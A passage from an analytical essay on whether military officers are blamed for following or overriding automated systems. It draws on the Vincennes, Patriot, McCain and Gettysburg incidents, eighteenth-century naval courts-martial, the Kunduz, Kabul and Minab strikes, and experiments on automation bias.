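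Several of the crew later remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet. The tapes show that it was at that altitude while falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The officer coordinating air defence passed the reports of a descent to Rogers without checking the readout on his own console. Rogers had already held his fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, against that officer's advice. When it came within ten miles, Rogers had less than a minute to decide, and he fired.

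Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. But the large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude as it changed, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays.

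*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official record doesn't support this. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Some of the crew misread the data and others didn't look at it, so they departed from what the system showed without knowing it. Nobody aboard made the kind of choice that the captain at the river faces.

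Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the facts he had. But Crist sent the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check what he was telling his captain. Crowe objected that such a letter is supposed to be private, stay out of the officer's record and not affect his prospects, which was hardly possible after so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home* names the officer as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig.

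The Washington Post (1990) reported that both men later received medals for meritorious service. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, and neither citation mentioned the airliner. Rogers retired as a captain in 1991, but most captains never become admirals, so his final rank is not evidence of a penalty.

Crowe's reasoning is close to the opposite of a zero-defect culture. He wrote that no combat operation is flawless and that an error does not necessarily make anyone culpable. He also argued that a captain in battle cannot double-check every report and has to rely on his team. Rogers could therefore cite his reliance on trained subordinates, much as Hay's commander would cite the software, and the subordinates could cite combat stress.

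Politics may also have helped the crew avoid punishment. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and court-martialing the captain would have undercut that position.

### Patriot crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot ground-based missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both men aboard, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

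The Patriot crews acted after the system misidentified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software".

That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to deliberate. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 per cent,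 which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements.

An operator who doubted a warning also had little to check it against. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The science board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

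The science board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* also treats the loss of effective human control as the main human failure, and argues that crews, not the automation, must decide whether to shoot. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. Both he and the science board could be right, because the board's complaint was that the design did not suit that war. Retraining went slowly, and a decade later DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

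The science board's public summary does not discuss discipline. The Army held a separate board of inquiry, but it remains unclear whether anyone was punished. This is the most frustrating gap in the four cases, because the Patriot crews are the clearest example of people following an approved system into a fatal error. An operator could have argued that he did what the Army had trained him to do, and the science board's findings would have supported him. It is unknown whether anyone needed that defence or whether it worked.

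### The McCain's steering console

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died in the collision.

The ship had a touchscreen system for steering and speed. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both, and ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. The crew accidentally moved the steering to that console as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, and nobody realised that the sailor beside him had it. The crew then tried to slow down, but they had not linked the controls for the two propeller shafts, so only one shaft slowed at first and the ship swung further towards the tanker.

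The steering was in backup manual mode, which removes much of the computer's assistance and lets one console take the steering from another without the agreement of anyone at the console losing control. Sanchez, the captain, reportedly preferred this mode because he distrusted the more automated ones. If so, his distrust of the automation led him to give up a safeguard it provided. But backup mode was part of the approved system, and he had no computer-recommended course to reject.

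The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, traced the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It found that the touchscreen design made the operators' errors more likely, and that backup mode contributed by allowing the accidental transfer. It also faulted the bridge team for losing track of what was happening and not following the emergency procedure for lost steering. The Navy's review found that some sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system and had too little training on this one. In 2019 the Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

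The Navy nevertheless prosecuted individuals. It removed Sanchez and his second-in-command from their posts and announced charges against Sanchez that included negligent homicide. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of dereliction of duty, received a reprimand, forfeited some pay and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering console also pleaded guilty to dereliction and lost a rank. More senior people lost their jobs too, including the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet. But the Navy brought criminal charges against people who had used the console or trained others to use it, and not against anyone who had designed or bought it.

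The Navy was under unusual pressure to punish somebody. Two months earlier another destroyer in the same fleet, the USS Fitzgerald, had collided with a merchant ship and lost seven sailors. ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice* recounts that the Navy fired the Fitzgerald's captain, Commander Bryce Benson, and gave him a letter of reprimand. Either step alone made it virtually certain he would never be promoted. After the second collision, angry members of Congress summoned the Navy's top admiral, and in ProPublica's view its leaders needed a grand gesture to satisfy their critics.

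The prosecutions and the safety board's findings are compatible. Safety investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident, while a court-martial decides whether a particular person failed in a duty. A captain can fail in his duty even when his console is badly designed. But other captains could be discouraged that flaws in equipment the Navy had bought and installed did not save Sanchez's career.

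### The Gettysburg and its own side's jets

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second missed another jet by one or two plane-lengths. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

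The equipment was giving the crew false or incomplete information. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, describes repeated faults in the system that identifies friendly aircraft and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre and did not know the identification system was faulty. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The crew should have recognised the aircraft as friendly from other information.

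The crew were also badly prepared to notice the problem. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the rest of its group, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain had still not ordered a ceasefire almost five minutes after the first report of firing.

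In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members did not step in firmly enough to stop a mistake. The Navy also found that the identification fault affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects since the incident.

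The investigators still held that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They acknowledged that some earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control. But they counted the poor state of his equipment and his crew's lack of proficiency against him, because he had been in a position to understand both problems and reduce the danger.

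This is a much stricter test than the one Rogers faced. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, most of which came from his subordinates. Rogers would have looked much worse if he had been judged on all the information available on his ship, since a console close to him showed the airliner's true altitude. If the Navy now expects a captain to know when an approved system is unreliable, having followed a faulty one gives a commander little protection.

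It is less clear how the finding affected the career of the captain, Justin Hodges. Air Force Times and The War Zone both write that he was "relieved" in January 2025, a word the Navy also uses for routine handovers. Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) reports that he left on schedule after taking command in February 2023, and that Navy officials described the circumstances as regular. They could not immediately say where he was going next or whether he had received the customary end-of-tour award. The handover took place ten months before the Navy released its findings, so it would not reflect any later penalty.

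The Truman's captain, Dave Snowden, fared worse in the short term. In February 2025, the carrier collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. Nobody was hurt, but the Navy dismissed Snowden that month for a loss of confidence in his ability to command.

### Comparing the four

The table sorts the cases by how the crew's actions related to the system. Only the Patriot crews fit neatly into a category.

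| Case | The crew and the system | Known consequences for careers |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Departed from correct data without realising it | No discipline; the captain and the air-defence officer later received medals |
| Patriot, 2003 | Followed wrong classifications | Unclear |
| McCain, 2017 | Neither; lost track of the steering while using a backup mode | The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction and retired; the Navy removed several others |
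| Gettysburg, 2024 | Relied on a faulty picture despite other evidence | Investigators faulted the captain, who left on schedule; the Navy withheld other penalties |

As far as the public record shows, the officers of the Vincennes suffered least, though they should have suffered most if departing from an approved system were what ruined careers. The setting of the error seems to explain the outcomes better. Rogers and Hodges both fired in combat at what they took to be an attack, and both finished their tours. Sanchez, Benson and Snowden had collisions while navigating, and the Navy removed all three. Perhaps the Navy forgives a captain more readily for a wrong guess about an enemy than for poor seamanship. But the two fatal collisions killed American sailors and drew congressional scrutiny of the Navy, while the dead on the airliner were mostly citizens of a country with which the United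 States was exchanging fire. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

These cases also don't provide a rate. They are well documented because they ended in disaster or came close to it. Estimating the risk of departing from a system would require knowing how often officers do so, how often they are wrong, and what happens to them when they are. An officer who ignored a false Patriot warning and let a friendly jet fly home would not appear in any of these investigations.

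Most of the technology in these cases also differs from modern AI. Aegis and Patriot sorted radar tracks largely by rules engineers had written in advance, and the McCain's console only passed on the crew's commands. Fogarty's team could replay the Vincennes tapes and establish, second by second, what each operator's screen had shown. An investigator reviewing a chatbot's advice may find that the same question now produces a different answer, or that the department has since replaced the model. That could make it harder to prove whether an officer should have followed the advice.

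Officers cannot learn from the published report on the Gettysburg what consequences follow an error with a faulty system, because the Navy removed the names of those it held responsible and any punishments they received. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" and saw no obligation to publish the results. For a time, even the squadron whose jet the ship had destroyed did not know what action the Navy had taken. Its aircrew's accounts of the shooting ended up on social media, and the investigators explained that the aircrew had been upset by what looked to them like a lack of accountability.

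## Does following procedure protect an officer when the outcome is bad?

Two Royal Navy cases suggest that following procedure can save an officer in one court but do very little for him in another. In 1747 the navy dismissed an admiral who had broken formation to attack and failed to beat the enemy. Ten years later it shot another admiral who had also failed, though he had taken care to keep formation.

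### Mathews, Lestock and Byng

A sailing warship carried most of its guns along its sides, so fleets usually fought in a single line. Admirals controlled the line with flag signals, which captains interpreted using the printed Fighting Instructions.

Off Toulon in February 1744, Admiral Thomas Mathews was chasing a French and Spanish fleet that seemed about to escape. His line was incomplete because the rear division, under Vice-Admiral Richard Lestock, was miles behind. Mathews hoisted the signal to engage, turned out of the line and attacked with the ships nearest to him. But he also left the signal for the line flying, and Lestock, who was on bad terms with him, obeyed that one. Lestock's division stayed in formation and barely fought, and the enemy escaped with the loss of one ship.

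Lestock argued at his court-martial that he could not have attacked without breaking the line that his commander, Mathews, was still ordering him to keep. The court acquitted him in 1746, and the Navy promoted him and gave him a new command. Another court dismissed Mathews the next year. The charges also covered his failure to press the enemy afterwards, so leaving the line may not have been enough to ruin him.

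Admiral John Byng had Mathews's case in mind in May 1756, when he met a French fleet off Minorca, where the French were besieging a British garrison. His leading ships attacked and suffered badly while the rest, including Byng's own, lagged behind. When his flag captain wanted to press on, Byng pointed out that the signal for the line of battle was flying. He said Mathews's misfortune had been to attack without bringing his force down together, and that he meant to avoid it. The French withdrew in good order, Byng returned to Gibraltar, and the garrison surrendered.

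Byng's court-martial cleared him of cowardice but convicted him of failing to do his utmost to defeat the French and relieve the garrison. In 1749, Parliament had made death the only penalty for that offence. The judges asked for mercy, George II refused, and a firing squad shot Byng in March 1757.

Byng kept the line because the cases of Mathews and Lestock suggested that it was the safe choice. But keeping the line was only one of his duties, and the court punished him for neglecting the line's purpose, which was to beat the enemy. The naval historian N. A. M. Rodger argues that Byng's execution made later British officers more aggressive, because they now had more to fear from caution than from a failed attack.

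A service that punishes wrongful obedience harshly enough makes its officers reckless rather than timid. Suppose an admiral expected Mathews's fate, which he counted as a loss of 10, if he wrongly broke the line, and Byng's, which he counted as a loss of 100, if he wrongly kept it. By the same rule for deviating that applied to the captain at the river, he would break the line whenever he thought there was more than a 9 per cent chance that he should (10/110).

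Historians have doubts about how rigid the instructions were. Later writers, including John Creswell, argued that they were mainly a commander's directions to his captains, which he could add to or change by signal. These writers were disputing an older account, which held that the instructions made the line almost sacred and that the verdict on Mathews confirmed it. In the year of Mathews's dismissal, George Anson abandoned his line off Cape Finisterre to chase a weaker French squadron, won, and received a peerage. Pursuing a fleeing enemy was a recognised exception, so Anson was hardly breaking the instructions. Edward Hawke's case is harder to reconcile with a rigid rule, because he left the line at Toulon as a captain and took the only prize of the battle, and in 1756 the Navy sent him to replace Byng.

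If the later writers are right, Byng had more freedom than he believed, and fear of Mathews's fate held him back more than the written rules did. Politics also affected both outcomes. Lestock had friends in government, and the ministers who had sent Byng to Minorca late, with a weak fleet, were glad to see the public blame him.

### Kunduz and Kabul

The inquiries into two American air strikes in Afghanistan are a more recent comparison. Investigators in both had to decide how much it mattered whether people had followed the rules, though neither inquiry concerned an AI recommendation.

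On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government building that the Taliban had seized. In April 2016 U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published an investigation that described a long chain of failures. The aircraft had taken off early to answer an emergency, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. A communications failure cut the crew off from updates. They moved away from the city because they thought somebody had fired a missile at them, and from that distance the coordinates of the right building pointed their sensors at an open field.

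The crew looked for a large building near the field that matched the description they had received, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. About a minute before firing, they gave their headquarters the hospital's coordinates, and nobody there noticed the match with a site on the no-strike list. The attack lasted about half an hour.

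The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command, and nobody faced a court-martial. Médecins Sans Frontières thought this far too lenient. But a reprimand or the loss of a command can rule out promotion, as the Navy's treatment of the Fitzgerald's captain showed.

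The Kabul strike came on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American service members and many Afghans. American forces, expecting another attack, followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They mistook the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber, and apparently his water containers for explosives. A drone's missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

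Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He left decisions about punishment to commanders. The two generals Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin consulted recommended none, and Austin agreed. His spokesman attributed the strike to a breakdown in process, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

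The findings only partly support the conclusion that the Kabul team escaped punishment by following procedure and the Kunduz crew suffered for breaking it. Investigators found breaches of binding rules at Kunduz and no breaches of the law at Kabul. But Said's review described people at Kabul who carried out the procedure badly, and Austin's spokesman conceded that the process had failed. The Kabul team was protected by a judgment that its members had made honest mistakes within the law.

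The evidence of faulty reasoning was also similar in the two strikes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes both to confirmation bias. A strict reviewer could have called the misreading of Ahmadi's day negligent, and a lenient one could have blamed the Kunduz crew's mistake on a broken radio and a rushed departure. An official finding about compliance may therefore partly reflect how strict the reviewers chose to be.

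Several other differences could explain the contrast:

- The Kunduz target was a hospital whose coordinates the military already had. No list could have warned the Kabul team about Ahmadi.
- The gunship crew had half an hour in which to notice the mistake. The drone fired once.
- The Kabul team believed they were stopping an imminent attack on Americans at the airport, and the recent bombing made that fear reasonable. The case for urgency at Kunduz was weaker.
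- Different officials, serving under different presidents, decided on the punishments.

Two strikes are too few to show how much each of these contributed. They do show that breaching procedure can lead to punishment even when an investigation spreads the blame widely, and that ten civilian deaths need not damage anyone's career if reviewers accept that the decision was lawful.

Crootof finds this lack of accountability deplorable. Criminal law generally punishes wilful acts, so people accused of recklessness can reply that accidents happen in war. She proposes ways to compensate civilians harmed by such accidents, which would also give the institution a reason to prevent them. Her argument is mainly about what states owe their victims. A military can decide whether to pay compensation separately from whether to end the career of an officer who made an honest mistake.

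### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

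O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the official inquiry comes from unnamed officials. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation would follow, including interviews with everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, describe the early finding more cautiously, writing that US forces were "likely responsible".

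Officials have said much less on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise-missile base. Archived pages from the school's website show that it was next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to persuade him that the missile was American, which contradicts the preliminary assessment. He gave no other explanation for the evidence.

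Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. An official told reporters that Central Command had had the findings since April, and said the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

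Most accounts blame old information for the strike on the Iranian school. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cites New York Times reporting that the military's inquiry would probably fault outdated targeting data. The missile, a Tomahawk, was apparently part of an attack on the neighbouring base. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare recent images with older ones to notice the change. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts said it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

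AI's role is much less certain. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, working through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The school was hit on the same day, so it is reasonable to ask whether Maven proposed the site. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that House Democrats did ask, but no one has published a finding that it did. Semafor's sources blamed people, while O'Connor refers to press reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Both accounts remain allegations until the Pentagon releases its report.

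They may also be compatible. Suppose an analyst failed to update the file on the base, the software passed the old entry into a list of targets, and a hurried officer trusted the result and approved it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths have often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

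Even proof that Maven recommended the school would not show that anyone made a defensive decision. No public evidence suggests that an officer doubted the target and approved it anyway, and an officer who saw only the old file would not have doubted it.

The Pentagon has not announced any punishments either. The official described failures going back years, so the case could end as Kabul did, because it is hard to discipline one officer for a mistake many offices made over a long period. It could also end as Kunduz did if investigators find that particular people skipped required checks.

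Much would then depend on which checks the rules still required. Crootof writes that under President Biden the Pentagon hired about 166 people and set up institutions to reduce civilian harm, and that Hegseth's department later dismantled those institutions. Dropping a safeguard also makes it easier for an officer to comply with the rules. If the rules no longer required a fresh look at the satellite pictures, everyone involved at Minab could have followed procedure, and the strike would still have hit the school.

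### Obeying the rules and agreeing with the software

Compliance protected Lestock because he could point to a specific signal and a sympathetic court judged him by it. Byng could point to the same signal, but his judges held him to a broader duty to do his utmost. Investigators applied a similarly broad test to the captain of the Gettysburg, judging his decision against all the information available to him. Following a narrow rule is a good defence only if reviewers treat that rule as the officer's whole duty, and the officer cannot be sure of that in advance.

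None of these officers cited a machine's recommendation as a defence, and that defence is weaker than it sounds. A procedure sets out what an officer must do before deciding, such as consulting the latest intelligence, confirming the target and obtaining approval, while a recommendation is one possible decision. Suppose the rules at the river require the captain to read any scouting report from the past six hours before choosing a crossing. If she accepts the software's choice without opening the report, she has broken the rules. She can still reject that choice and comply, as long as she reads the report first and records her reasons.

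At Kunduz, always trusting the targeting system would have misled the crew at first and helped them later. The coordinates initially led their sensors to an empty field, and they were right to doubt what they saw. When the system later pointed to the correct building, they should not have ignored it. Whatever the system indicated, they needed to confirm what the building was before firing.

An institution can blur this distinction by demanding paperwork only from officers who reject the software's recommendation. Suppose each rejection requires a written justification, attached evidence and a superior's signature. If an officer completes each of these three steps properly 95 per cent of the time, and slips are independent, about 14 per cent of rejections will contain at least one procedural fault (1 − 0.95³). Acceptances will contain none, because accepting has no required steps. After a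 bad outcome, an investigator could find a breach of procedure only by an officer who had rejected the recommendation, even if that officer had thought harder about the decision than anyone else in the unit.

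## What do experiments show about accountability and deference to algorithms?

The accidents and inquiries leave many explanations open because each case differs from the others in several ways. An experimenter can change one thing, such as what people are held accountable for, and keep the rest the same. In the 1990s, psychologists ran experiments of this kind with the automated aids then spreading through airliner cockpits.

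### What people have to answer for

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a typical set-up. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to stay on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

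Over the eight flights, the aid made six recommendations that the map or gauges contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong recommendations, and 23 per cent of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right 82 per cent of the time when the actual figure was 94 per cent. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall than those without it (89 out of 100, against 84), so they would have done worse by ignoring it altogether.

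In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce errors in using automation. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students made fewer errors with the automation when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to justify only another part of the job, such as speed, did not bring the same improvement.

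Fear of criticism can make people check more carefully, which complicates the case against zero-defect culture. A captain has more reason to open the scouting report when held accountable for choosing the right river crossing than when held accountable for deciding quickly or for how often the unit logs in to Maven. But the experimenters tested the effect of holding students accountable for accuracy. They did not judge students more leniently for errors that the aid had recommended, and such leniency might make an approved tool a safe choice for an officer's career.

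Being told they were accountable affected professional pilots less than it affected the students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested trained pilots on airline-style cockpit automation and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots already answer to an employer, a licensing authority and their passengers, so an experimenter's request may add little. The same could be true of officers. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whichever group they had been assigned to. This doesn't establish that feeling accountable causes careful checking, since conscientious pilots might do both.

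These experiments also mix two kinds of error that *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates. In weak automation bias, people follow a system without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. Accountability for accuracy is an obvious remedy for the weak form, because it gives people a reason to check. It does less for the captain at the river, who has already checked, and it could make her behaviour worse if her superiors judge a wrong override more harshly than a wrong acceptance.

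Researchers have done little to follow this up. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, found surprisingly few studies. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), 40 people worked alongside an AI system on a task, and those who were accountable shared more resources with it. However, the sample was small, and sharing resources with a machine is quite different from obeying it.

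### The cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. The director of a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point emailed 529 cadets, and 236 took part in May 2025. The researchers compared them with the 702 respondents to an identical public survey in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

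Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, five easy and five hard, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

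The researchers measured errors only in the easy rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
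| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

Kahn and colleagues call the 20 and 143 cases automation bias, and the 229 and 718 cases algorithm aversion. They conclude that the cadets were much less prone to automation bias and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. The conclusion about automation bias is sound within limits, but the one about algorithm aversion is based on a doubtful count.

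The researchers write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which implies roughly 519 easy rounds with advice. The reported total of 516 must therefore include nearly all of them, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet.

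The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and in 229 of those (44 per cent of all rounds) the cadet kept the first answer. But cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. Even if they did somewhat worse against the clock, in many of the 229 rounds the cadet had presumably already named the right aircraft and had nothing to change when the AI agreed. So we can't conclude from the 44 per cent figure for algorithm aversion that cadets rejected good advice nearly half the time, or as often as civilians did.

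The finding on automation bias holds up better. When the researchers looked only at rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, the gap remained, at 8.3 against 18.2 per cent. In some of these rounds, though, the participant had made the same mistake as the AI from the start. Deferring to the AI may also have been reasonable for the civilians. Their practice scores for telling the aircraft apart were barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

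It's less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Participants' knowledge of AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people got used to chatbots in between. They reply that sorting aircraft by wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is a fair point about participants' first answers, but less so about their decisions to trust an algorithm's correction.

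The cadets paid more attention to testing than to whether the adviser was a machine. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was labelled well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while AI and human advice produced almost the same rate. For the civilians, neither label made a significant difference. Official approval of a tool resembles the "extensive testing" label, so officers might give approved software more weight because they assume somebody has tested it. In this experiment, the researchers made the advice labelled well tested wrong as often as the rest, but the cadets had no way of knowing that.

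Nothing in the experiment put a career at risk. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course for finishing, regardless of how many aircraft they got wrong, and no superior would ask why they had overruled the algorithm. The results are therefore a useful baseline for how future officers treat advice when they have no reason to protect themselves. If serving officers followed wrong advice much more often than 8 per cent of the time in a similar task with consequences attached, the consequences would be one plausible reason, but so would differences in rank and experience. The researchers want to repeat the test with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

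They also raise the possibility, related to career protection, that standard procedures could tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would then come from the organisation's decision rather than from operator bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

### What makes senior officers trust AI

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied much more senior people, officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented options whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

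Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Nine features varied:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, from relaying messages to carrying out strikes
- its precision
- how much control people kept
- how many civilians died
- how many American soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
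- who regulated it
- which other country used it

Officers then rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. The highest level, 1,000 to 2,000 deaths, lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, two or fewer. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 over none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with some human control. It made no real difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or France also had it.

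These officers evidently did not defer to machines unthinkingly. One wrote that AI should never have the final "GO/NOGO decision", and another would require more than 95 per cent accuracy before accepting a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

Officers who favoured congressional approval for the military's use of AI trusted it more, by 0.14. Lushenko comments that such approval may help shield commanders when things go wrong. But the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and he did not ask officers whether they were thinking about blame. They might equally have thought that a system Congress had examined would be safer or more lawful.

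Trust is also a poor guide to whether officers will follow a tool. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve AI they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. An officer who follows software to avoid blame could rate it poorly in a survey and still do what it recommends.

### Kentucky's bail judges

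Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used bail decisions in Kentucky to study whether an official recommendation changes decisions even when it adds nothing to the prediction behind it. Unlike the surveys, the study covers real decisions by people with reputations to lose.

Within a day of an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money bail to get out of jail. The employee also had a risk level to report, based on a checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 to 24 was high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring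 unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

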